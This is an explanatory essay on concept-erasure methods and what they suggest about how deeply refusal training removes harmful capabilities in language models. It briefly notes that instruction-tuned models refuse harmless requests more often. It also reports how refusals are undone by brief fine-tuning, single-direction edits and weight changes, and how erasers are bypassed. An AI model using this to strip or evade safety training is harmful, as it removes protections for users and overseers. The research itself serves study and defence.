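# What concept erasure research shows about the depth of refusal training in language models

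## Refusal training and four meanings of "shallow"

Concept erasure is a family of methods for editing a neural network's internal representations so that a specified class of predictors can no longer read a chosen attribute from them, such as the language of a text or the gender of the person it describes. Over roughly a decade, researchers have often found that they could recover a seemingly erased attribute by using a different predictor or a little more training. Erasure research bears on whether refusal training, the stage at which developers teach a language model to decline harmful requests (also called safety fine-tuning), removes a harmful capability or only stops it from showing. The difference matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and alter their parameters to try to bring out any harmful capability that the training left in place.

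### From base model to chat model

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it gets. It may answer a question or add more questions in the same style, and it has no settled habit of refusing. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which compares training stages across several model families, reports that base models almost never refuse, while their instruction-tuned counterparts refuse reliably but also refuse harmless requests more often.

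The change usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests with example answers, using refusals as the answers to harmful requests, and adjust the parameters to make each token of the example answers more probable. Preference training follows, and the overview *Large Language Models* (2026) describes two common forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and a learning algorithm trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimization drops the second model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To teach refusal, the developers make a refusal the preferred answer in the pair. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the team behind Index SLM, a small language model, tried both a curated collection of human-written refusals and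 refusals that the model itself produced when instructed to refuse, and kept the model's own. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names another method, deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about a written safety policy before it answers.

Safety data is a small part of this training. Olmo 3 is a family of models with a fully published training recipe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses that recipe and reports 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Two safety datasets supply about 60,000 of the examples and 14,000 of the pairs.

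Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) followed refusal through the training pipeline in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, using the intermediate models that the makers had also released. They put harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter version and had an automated judge count the answers that gave substantive help. On one benchmark, the rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then raised it, and reinforcement learning brought it back down to 3.9%. On a second benchmark, the rate was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% for the final model. Nearly all of the improvement came from the supervised stage, and the later stages, which serve many aims besides safety, reversed some of it.

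That ranking does not always hold. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with three methods, matching the data as closely as the methods allowed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of harmful answers on a set of direct and disguised requests fell from 65.5% to 34.3% with plain supervised training, to 6.7% when the examples included reasoning about safety, and to 1.2% with preference training. The preference pairs in this study were largely about safety, while Olmo 3's cover chat, mathematics and much else. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement between the results.

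The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, but it did not necessarily refuse the other 61%, because it can also fail to help by drifting off the subject. An unsafe-answer rate mixes compliance (whether a model attempts a harmful request) with competence (whether its attempt would be any good). The safety average in the developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), mixes them further by combining refusal rates with the error rate on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. A model can therefore improve its score by declining more or by knowing less.

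### What open weights let a user change

Because a closed model stays behind its developer's interface, the developer can put filters around it, watch for misuse, patch it or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how releasing the weights weakens this control. Users can switch off any filter outside the model and train the model further, for good or bad ends. Copies spread, and nobody can recall them or monitor their use centrally. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that after release it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access.

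The only remaining protection is whatever the parameters themselves provide. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. A model's tamper resistance is how much data, computation and skill that takes. Tamper resistance matters more as open models improve. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the British government's AI safety institute put the most capable open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

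### Activations, directions and probes

The network processes text through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of ordinary size. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand numbers long. This list, or vector, is the token's activation at that layer. One can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is a line in that space along which some concept or behaviour varies.

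The language of a text is a convenient example. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, gave six models sentences in English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German, took the activation of each sentence's last token at every layer, and trained a linear probe on it. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that has a vector *w* and a constant *b* for each language. Given an activation *h*, it computes *w · h + b* for each language and picks the one with the highest result. Before the first layer, the probes did about as well as blind guessing, which would be right 20% of the time, presumably because the last token of a sentence is often only a punctuation mark. One layer later, they averaged between 93% and almost 100%, depending on the model. Averaged over all layers, accuracy ranged from 85.5% to 96.2%. The paper's headline figure of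 99.8% is higher than any of these averages, and the lower figures are safer to rely on. More flexible, nonlinear probes were barely more accurate in five of the six models, so flat boundaries are mostly enough to tell the languages apart.

A probe may find information that the model does not use. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as the one Srivastav (2026) made on a small Qwen model in *Steering the Language Axis*. Adding a push along the language direction turned the model's English output into Chinese, with 99.4% of the characters in Chinese script, compared with 2.7% for a random push of the same size. Srivastav also removed the language component from the activations while the model was writing Chinese. Removing it in the early and middle layers left the output unchanged, at 89% Chinese, but removing it at the last layer cut the share to 17.6%, and the model fell back on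 English. The model may therefore not use a component that separates two languages at a given layer, or later layers may rebuild the component after it is removed. In one example from a Llama model, a push along the language direction turned a refusal in Spanish into a refusal in English. This is a single case, but it suggests that the language of an answer and the decision to refuse can vary separately.

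Results also depend on the choice of probe. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) compared two kinds of probe for identifying which language a multilingual model works in internally. They gave systematically different results, with one showing a much stronger lean towards English. Erasure has the same problem, because LEACE (Least-squares Concept Erasure) guarantees only that no *linear* predictor can recover the attribute.

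### What "shallow" can mean

Critics of safety fine-tuning often call it shallow, and they mean at least four things by the word.

The most literal sense is *first-words* shallowness: the training changes the opening of an answer and little after it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply to harmful requests with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of cases. They then took the base model, which gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and started its replies for it with a short apology and refusal. The rate fell to 2.1%. The base model could already carry on a refusal, it seems, and the fine-tuning had only to get one started. To measure depth they compared the two models' predictions at each position *k* of a harmful answer:

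D(*k*) = KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here *x* is the request, *y_<k* is the answer up to that point, π is a model's probability distribution over the next token, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and far smaller afterwards. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute this drop to a weaker training signal, because once a refusal has begun, the base model already gives the remaining words high probability.

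*ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as the normal condition of current models, but it is not inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presented the training examples in stages and measured how much the finished model lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under the baseline training.

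*Few-dimensions* shallowness means that a behaviour depends on very few of the thousands of dimensions in a model's activations. The best-known claim of this kind, which Nguyen and colleagues review, is that refusal follows a single "refusal direction", the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Such a finding is easy to overinterpret, because a single direction can control a large capability. In the language example, pushing the activations along one direction switches a model from English to Chinese, but this doesn't mean that its command of Chinese is one-dimensional.

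Then there is *cheap-to-undo* shallowness, which is low tamper resistance under another name. Qi and colleagues gave an early measurement: a very brief run of further training took Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% harmful answers to 87.9%. But people count cost in different currencies. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, distinguish adapting a model with little data, adapting it by changing few parameters, and adapting it by controlling how it runs while leaving the parameters alone. They put all three on one scale, the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches a score δ on a task *T* when it has access to the model's weights θ:

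C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

No one can compute this quantity exactly, so the researchers found upper bounds by building short programs. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the figure does not apply to refusal, but the length of the program needed to undo a safeguard could in principle be measured the same way.

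*Capability-untouched* shallowness is the sense that matters most for risk, and it requires distinguishing suppression from removal. Suppression stops a capability from showing in behaviour while the model still has it. Removal leaves the capability absent, so that the model would need almost as much training to relearn it as to learn it from scratch. The Chinese company Moonshot was aiming at something nearer to removal when it cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar distinction for training that adds behaviour. Such training may make behaviours already within the model's reach more likely, which is elicitation, or it may extend that reach. Suppression is the reverse of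 elicitation, because it makes behaviours less likely while leaving them within the model's reach.

A common worry is that safety fine-tuning only suppresses what a model learned in pretraining. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, give this as a reason to start safety work during pretraining. The worry draws on the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches them a format. *Represented but misread* (2026) found partial support for this, since the knowledge survived post-training but more than the output format had changed. Where the test was informative, probes trained on either the base or the post-trained model also worked on the other when applied to the text being judged. From the middle layers onward, the researchers could swap the two models' activations for that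 text without changing the judgement. In some models, however, less information reached the position where the answer begins after post-training, and this change involved weights in the early layers.

That result is one case where refusal training is shallow in some of the four senses but not others, and other cases are easy to construct. Suppose a developer keeps a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data and then adds a flimsy refusal. The refusal may affect only the first words of the answer, depend on few dimensions and be easy to undo, but undoing it yields a model that complies without competence. Or a refusal might run through the whole answer and many components of the network, and be hard to undo, while the capability remains intact. If a capability returns after very little training, that training can hardly have taught it from nothing, so quick recovery of competence, not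 just compliance, is good evidence that the capability was suppressed. Slow recovery is much weaker evidence that the capability was missing, since it may only mean that the refusal was hard to undo.

Making refusal deeper in one sense can also make it worse in another. Nguyen and colleagues tested three training methods for refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, safety gains without a loss of general capability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small, targeted edits. None of the methods delivered all three. Some tension between these goals is to be expected, because if developers can adjust a refusal with a small edit, other people can too.

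### Two uses of erasure research

Erasure research suggests that refusal training may resemble a failed erasure, in which a weak predictor can no longer find an attribute but a stronger one can. Refusal training may similarly put harmful capability out of reach of ordinary requests, while a person with the weights has stronger means of finding it. If the resemblance holds, the history of erasure gives reason to expect that the hidden capability is recoverable. The resemblance is imperfect because an erasure method edits representations on purpose, while safety fine-tuning rewards certain outputs and changes representations only as a by-product. The evidence is also unsettled. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, classes the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing representations as a hypothesis specific to particular models and interventions.

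Refusal is also a concept that varies in a model's activations, as language does, so researchers can try to erase it and observe the result. If refusals stop and nothing else changes, that supports the view that refusal depends on only a few dimensions. If refusals persist or other abilities suffer, the mechanism is probably more entangled. The strength of the evidence in either case depends on the kind of edit and on whether the same edit would erase a concept that everyone agrees is deep just as easily.

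## How linear concept erasure works

Much of the early work on concept erasure dealt with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News. Differences between such vectors often encode relations, so simple arithmetic can complete analogies, and some of the completions were sexist: "he is to doctor as she is to" gave "nurse". The researchers took ten word pairs such as she/he and daughter/son, computed the ten differences, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them. If *g* is a vector of length one along that direction, they "neutralised" a word's vector *x* by subtracting its component along *g*:

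x → x − (x · g) g

They then rescaled the result to length one. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender component. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of embedding quality hardly changed.

The weak point was the choice of direction, which relied on ten hand-picked pairs. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) measured how much gender information this kind of edit leaves behind. They labelled words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the he–she direction, and a linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. After they projected out ten hand-picked differences, including the he–she direction that had defined the labels, a new classifier still got 80.7% right using the rest of the vector.

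### Learning the directions from data

Their alternative, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), finds the directions by training classifiers. It first fits a linear classifier for the attribute, with weight vector *w*. It then projects every activation onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors to which *w* gives a score of zero, which makes that classifier useless. INLP repeats these steps on what remains until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class. For a two-class attribute, each round removes one dimension. On the word vectors, removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked ones. After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%.

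INLP fixed the dependence on human intuition, but it is wasteful. The direction that best *predicts* an attribute is generally not the one whose removal does most to hide it, so a round can use up a dimension and leave much of the signal in place. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, therefore set the problem up as a game between a projection *P* and a predictor θ:

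min over θ, max over P of Σ loss(y, θᵀPx)

The predictor is chosen to minimize the loss on examples with activation *x* and label *y*, while the projection *P*, which may remove only *k* dimensions, is chosen to maximize it. For least-squares regression, the exact solution is to remove the covariance between the activations and the label. The researchers had no such formula for classification, so they let *P* range over a larger, convex set of matrices and alternated gradient steps for the predictor and *P*. They named this method R-LACE (Relaxed Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure).

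On word vectors, R-LACE reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to almost 50% by removing one dimension, while INLP had not reached that level after removing 20. This overturned the earlier paper's conclusion that the gender subspace has dozens to hundreds of directions. That estimate reflected the counting method more than how the vectors store gender.

The researchers also ran R-LACE on small greyscale photographs of faces, treating each image's pixels as the vector. Erasing "wears glasses" put something like sunglasses on every face, so a linear classifier could no longer identify the people with glasses. This kind of erasure makes groups alike but doesn't necessarily remove the attribute from the picture.

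*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference between the two class means hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the neighbourhoods of other words less. Nobody had yet proved why the class means should be enough.

### Linear guardedness and the equal-means theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) provided the proof, which relies on a precise definition of the goal of erasure, called linear guardedness. For an activation *x* with class *z*, a linear predictor outputs *Ax + b*, one score per class. A constant predictor has *A* = 0, so it ignores the activation. Linear guardedness holds when no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant one, for any loss that is convex in the predictor's output. Convex losses include squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training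 classifiers.

The theorem is that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least the function's value at the average. Within each class, replace every activation by the class mean. By Jensen's inequality this cannot raise the expected loss, so

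E[L(Ax + b, z)] ≥ E[L(A·E[x | z] + b, z)] = E[L(A·E[x] + b, z)]

The equality holds because every class mean equals the overall mean E[x]. The last expression is the loss of a predictor that always outputs the same scores, *A·E[x] + b*. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

For the other half, start from the best constant guess under cross-entropy, which assigns each class its actual frequency, and ask whether a small change in the weights would help. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weights for class *i* is

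P(z = i) · (E[x] − E[x | z = i])

If the class mean differs from the overall mean, this gradient is not zero, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. So if no linear predictor can improve on the constant guess, the means must be equal. The same difference between means appears in the covariance between the activation and the class label, so zero covariance is a third equivalent condition, and the most useful one for building an eraser.

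A linear rule can still classify accurately when the class means are equal, because the guarantee covers convex losses and accuracy is not one. Suppose the activation is a single number, equal to 1 in nine cases out of ten and −9 in the tenth for one class, with the signs reversed for the other. Both means are zero, and logistic regression fitted to equal numbers from each class learns nothing. Yet predicting the first class whenever the number is positive, and the second otherwise, is right 90% of the time. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a related point about rankings in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Even with equal means, a linear score can carry information about which of two examples belongs to which class. The definition in *Null It Out* is stricter in this respect than the one the theorem covers, because it required that no linear classifier be more accurate than always guessing the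 majority class.

The theorem also implies a limit on how many directions an eraser has to remove. The means of *k* classes differ along at most *k* − 1 directions, so erasing a two-class attribute never requires removing more than one, however widely the network spreads the information. Whether a request is harmful or harmless is a two-class attribute, and the refusal direction is a difference between two class means. One direction is enough to equalise the means of any two classes, so its being enough here doesn't show that refusal training is "shallow" in the few-dimensions sense.

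### The LEACE formula

Many edits equalise the class means. Setting every activation to zero would do it. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. Let μ be the mean activation, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, and Σ_xz their covariance with the class labels. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where *W* is the inverse square root of Σ, *W⁺* reverses it, and *P* is the orthogonal projection onto the space that the columns of *W*Σ_xz span. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

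The edit first whitens the data by subtracting the mean and multiplying by *W*, so that the activations vary equally in all directions and no two coordinates correlate. It then projects out the part of the whitened vector that lies along the directions associated with the class. Finally, it unwhitens the result by multiplying by *W⁺*, which restores the original scales and correlations, and adds the mean back. Whitening is needed because it makes directions at right angles uncorrelated, so the part removed could not have been predicted linearly from the part that remains.

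For a single attribute the formula is shorter. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), which erases a measure of spatial extent from a network's activations, writes it as

r(x) = x − σ σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

where σ is the covariance between the activations and the attribute. Nothing here requires training, and once someone has fitted the formula on labelled data, it applies to new activations without labels. But μ, Σ and σ come from a sample. As He and colleagues point out, guardedness is exact on that sample and does not automatically extend to new data.

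### A worked example in two dimensions

Take two equally common classes with mean activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and let the covariance matrix of all the data together be

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The classes differ only in the first coordinate, *x₁*. The second, *x₂*, has the same mean in both, but it correlates with *x₁*.

The covariance σ points along (1, 0). Its length cancels in the short formula, so one can use (1, 0) itself. The inverse of Σ is ⅓[[2, −1], [−1, 2]], which gives σᵀΣ⁻¹x = (2x₁ − x₂)/3 and σᵀΣ⁻¹σ = 2/3. Their ratio is x₁ − x₂/2. LEACE subtracts this from the first coordinate and leaves the second alone:

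(x₁, x₂) → (x₂/2, x₂)

Applying the three steps in order gives the same answer. Whitening takes the point (2, 2) to about (1.15, 1.15), projection takes that to (0.37, 1.37), and unwhitening takes that to (1, 2).

LEACE's mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)². With variances of 2 and a covariance of 1, that is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Orthogonal projection along (1, 0) sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), and its mean squared change is the variance of *x₁*, which is 2. Both edits move both class means to (0, 0), so both achieve linear guardedness. LEACE changes the activations less because it replaces the first coordinate with x₂/2, the best linear prediction of *x₁* from *x₂*. It is an oblique projection, meaning it moves points at a slant rather than at right angles to the line they land on. The two edits differ here because the coordinates are correlated. According to *MidSteer* (2026), projecting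 out a concept's direction coincides with LEACE when the activations have zero mean and are already white (uncorrelated, with unit variance).

INLP does worse on these data. The best least-squares classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1). It gives *x₂* a negative weight, although the classes do not differ in *x₂*, because subtracting some of *x₂* cancels noise in *x₁*. Projecting out (2, −1) leaves the class means different, at (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4), so INLP needs a second round. That round removes the only remaining dimension and puts every point at the origin, a mean squared change of 4.

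If the class of every activation is known during editing, shifting each class by its own mean makes an even smaller change, of size 1. Belrose and colleagues call this Oracle LEACE. It is of little use on new, unlabelled text.

### Tests on BERT

The standard test uses short online biographies, each labelled with the subject's gender and profession. The language model BERT turns each biography into a vector, an eraser removes gender, and researchers then measure how well linear classifiers predict gender and profession from the edited vector. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues compared INLP with R-LACE on vectors first compressed to 300 dimensions, refitting the profession classifier after each edit.

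| Edit | Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender is correct 53.5% of the time. One round of INLP thus achieved almost nothing, while a hundred rounds hid gender but lowered profession accuracy by seven points. R-LACE hid gender by removing only one direction, with almost no loss of profession accuracy.

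Belrose and colleagues ran LEACE on the same kind of data. Linear prediction of gender fell to chance, while profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, or to 78.1% when they refitted the profession classifier. On this evidence, LEACE preserves profession accuracy no better than R-LACE, though the two set-ups differ enough that a one-point gap means little. LEACE's advantages are that its erasure is exact on the fitting data and that it ran about a hundred times faster.

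The refitted classifier also shows that linearly guarding gender does not ensure fairness. The rate at which the classifier correctly recognised a profession differed between men and women by 0.198 before erasure and 0.084 after it. Refitting the classifier raised the gap to 0.158, even though its inputs still linearly guarded gender.

The gap between the number of dimensions INLP and LEACE remove is larger for attributes with many classes. The same team also erased part of speech from BERT's activations, using 18 categories such as noun and verb. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, as the theorem predicts. INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions over twenty rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category. After an edit that size, it is hard to tell whether a change in the model's behaviour comes from losing part of speech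 or from losing everything else in those dimensions, so the edit is not a reliable way to measure how much the model relies on part of speech.

Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, because later layers can rebuild what an earlier edit removed. They fitted the layers in order, passing the edited activations forward each time, because an edit at one layer changes the statistics of all the later ones. LEACE uses oblique projections, which can lengthen a vector, unlike orthogonal ones, and in some models the activations grew until the computation failed. To prevent this, they blended LEACE with an orthogonal projection wherever LEACE would have increased the total variance. Any such blend still equalises the class means.

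### Keeping the information that a task needs

LEACE minimises the total change to the activations without regard to what they are for. If a useful label correlates with the erased attribute, as profession does with gender, some of the useful signal goes too. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, address this with SPLINCE (Simultaneous Projection for Linear Concept Removal and Covariance Preservation). It is also an oblique projection, but it has to meet two conditions:

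P σ_z = 0 and P σ_y = σ_y

Here σ_z is the covariance of the activations with the unwanted attribute, and σ_y is their covariance with the task label. The first condition is linear guardedness. The second keeps the task covariance unchanged. Among the projections that meet both conditions, SPLINCE picks the one that changes the activations least.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose σ_y points along (1, 1). LEACE changes it to (½, 1), halving the task covariance in the first coordinate. The only linear map that removes the attribute and preserves the task covariance sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of 2 instead of 1.5. If σ_y is closer to the attribute direction, along (3, 1), the map becomes (3x₂, x₂) and the change rises to 14. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) derives the general rule for keeping one direction exactly while removing another. If ρ is the cosine of the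 angle between them, the map must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.4 for (1, 1) and 3.2 for (3, 1). If the two directions coincide, no such linear map exists.

The benefit of SPLINCE depends on whether and how the classifier is retrained after the edit. In the example, LEACE, orthogonal projection and SPLINCE all leave the same information, the value of *x₂*, but write it into the first coordinate in different proportions. A linear classifier retrained on any of the three results would make the same predictions, as long as its training didn't penalise large weights. Holstege and colleagues prove this for SPLINCE and LEACE in general. The choice of method therefore matters when the classifier is retrained with regularisation or not retrained at all. The later layers of a language model normally aren't retrained, so they still rely on inputs in a particular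 form, which SPLINCE can help preserve.

Correlation between task and attribute causes a further difficulty that no choice of projection removes. Guardedness is a statement about the whole dataset. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues already noted that gender might be unreadable across all biographies and still be readable among the nurses, and in their experiments they trained each round of INLP within one randomly chosen profession. He and colleagues prove that for a two-class task and a two-class attribute the two aims conflict. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose the attribute makes no difference to the mean activation within either task class, and call the two task-class means *m₀* and *m₁*. The overall mean for attribute group *z* is then

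m₀ + π_z (m₁ − m₀)

where π_z is the share of that group in task class 1. The two attribute groups can have equal means only if their shares are equal, so that task and attribute are unrelated, or if *m₀* = *m₁*, so that the linear signal for the task has gone.

They also found the conflict in practice. Across 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, information about the erased attribute remained within the task classes after LEACE for all four vision models they tested. Their own variant equalises the attribute's means within each task class. On chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the task and the presence of a chest tube as the attribute, it restored most of the diagnostic performance that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE. With this variant, however, anyone who can predict the diagnosis can still infer something about the tube, since patients with a collapsed lung often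 have one.

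## How erased attributes are recovered

An eraser's guarantee covers a class of predictors and a set of data, so recovering the attribute requires a predictor outside that class or data outside that set. The available methods depend on a person's access. Some people can only read the edited vectors, others can train another model on them, and others have the whole network and can change the layers that produce the vectors.

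### Reading the edited vectors with other tools

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether two sets of "debiased" word embeddings still contained gender information. One set came from the projection method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The other, GN-GloVe, was trained from scratch with gender pushed into a single coordinate, which users can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, as measured before debiasing, and had a clustering algorithm sort them into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched the words' original gender bias for 92.5% of the words after Bolukbasi's edit and 85.6% in GN-GloVe, compared with 99.9% and 100% in the ordinary embeddings.

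The clusters survive because the edit changes where a word lies relative to "he" and "she" but hardly changes the distance between two supposedly neutral words. "Nurse" is no longer close to explicitly female words, yet it stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg counted the male-biased words among each profession's nearest neighbours. After Bolukbasi's edit, this count still correlated with the profession's original bias at 0.606, down from 0.747. They also trained a nonlinear classifier to tell male-biased from female-biased words, using 1,000 strongly biased words, and tested it on 4,000 others. It got 88.9% right after Bolukbasi's edit and 96.5% in GN-GloVe.

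The clustering algorithm, k-means, draws a flat boundary between two groups, so its success mostly reflects a badly chosen gender direction. Later methods such as INLP and LEACE choose better directions. The nonlinear classifier can also exploit a second weakness, and an example with four points is enough to show that no choice of direction based on class means will fix it.

In a simple example, class A consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with all four points equally common. Both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so the data already satisfy linear guardedness and LEACE leaves every point unchanged. But the product of the coordinates, *x₁x₂*, is 1 in class A and −1 in class B. A neural network with only two hidden units can find an equivalent rule by computing |*x₁ + x₂*|, which is 2 in class A and 0 in class B. All the information about the class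 is in the covariance between the coordinates, which is 1 in class A and −1 in class B.

Real activations behave similarly. He and colleagues tested LEACE on their 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. After erasure, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit the eraser and about 0.54 to 0.55 on new ones, so an audit that used only this probe would have passed all four vision models. But a small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on new photographs.

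A linear probe can miss information that another linear method recovers. *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (Sharma and Khattar, 2026) applied LEACE to the activations of an image classifier and then tried to tell pairs of image classes apart. A linear probe trained in small steps was right about 51% of the time, while a linear solver that computes the best weights directly was right between 83% and 96% of the time on the same activations. Rounding error in single-precision arithmetic had left a tiny but consistent trace of the class, which the solver amplified. Double precision removed the trace, but linear accuracy on new images was still 58.5% to 59.8% because class means estimated from a sample differ slightly from the true ones.

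### Training a new model on the edited vectors

People usually erase an attribute because they want to use the vectors for something else, and they expect a linear classifier trained on the edited vectors to be unable to use the attribute. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines when this expectation holds.

It can fail once the classifier has more than two labels. In the four-point example, a linear classifier can have one label per quadrant, with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The point (1, 1) gets the scores 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier picks the first quadrant, and it places the other three points correctly too. A second linear classifier, given only the chosen label, can then learn that the first and third quadrants mean class A. Neither classifier could have found the class alone. The scores are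 linear in the activation and contain no linear information about the class, but picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, which makes the class recoverable.

If the first classifier has only two labels, a second classifier cannot recover the erased attribute from its output, at least when both are simplified classifiers that report just two levels of confidence. Chaining two of these gives another classifier of the same kind, and guardedness already rules out recovery by any such classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT vectors of biographies after R-LACE had hidden gender. Little information about gender came through with two labels, but with four to eight, a second classifier could recover almost all of it from the output of a first one trained to leak it.

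The multiclass experiment measures what a classifier could leak if someone built it to leak. In the two-label experiments, ordinary profession classifiers leaked much less than classifiers trained to leak. Still, the result undermines an argument earlier work relied on, that a language model's output layer cannot recover an erased attribute because it is linear. The output layer is also a multiclass classifier, since it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

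Refitting the profession classifier in *LEACE* caused an unintended leak. Although the refitting aimed only to predict professions, it reversed about two-thirds of the reduction in the gender gap while raising accuracy by 0.8 points. Linear guardedness allows this because it applies to men and women overall, while the gap compares men and women in the same profession.

He and colleagues measured this kind of leakage. In their chest X-ray case, a hospital shares vectors for diagnosing a collapsed lung but wants to hide whether the patient had a chest tube. Because the two often go together, someone who knows only the diagnosis can rank patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker with only the vectors reached 0.804. The vectors still revealed more about tube status than the diagnosis alone does. When the attacker also knew the diagnosis and had to rank patients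 *within* each diagnosis group, the score was 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure and 0.5 for guessing. An auditor who saw only that 0.804 is lower than 0.886 might miss this, because LEACE had hidden the part of the signal that can be inferred from the diagnosis anyway.

A stronger eraser may not solve this problem. Suppose the task label and the private attribute are independent coin flips, and the edited vector records only whether they match. No predictor, linear or nonlinear, can guess the attribute from the vector alone better than chance, but anyone who also knows the task label can work it out with certainty. In the four-point example, too, each coordinate is useless alone, but the two together reveal the class. He and colleagues also prove that when task and attribute are correlated, a vector that is independent of the attribute but still informative about the task must leak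 information about the attribute within at least one task group.

### Changing the network

LEACE's guarantee covers the class means of the activations that a network currently produces. A person with the model's weights can train the layers that compute those activations further, and the guarantee does not cover the new activations that result.

Sharma and Khattar studied a restricted version of this situation, in which the attacker may change the layers before a LEACE eraser but not the eraser itself. They prove that if the eraser passes on any signal that a later linear classifier can read, an attacker who edits the earlier layers can get the attribute past it. Only a layer whose readable output never varies would prevent this, and such a layer would be useless. In practice the attack is even easier, because anyone who can edit the weights can delete the eraser.

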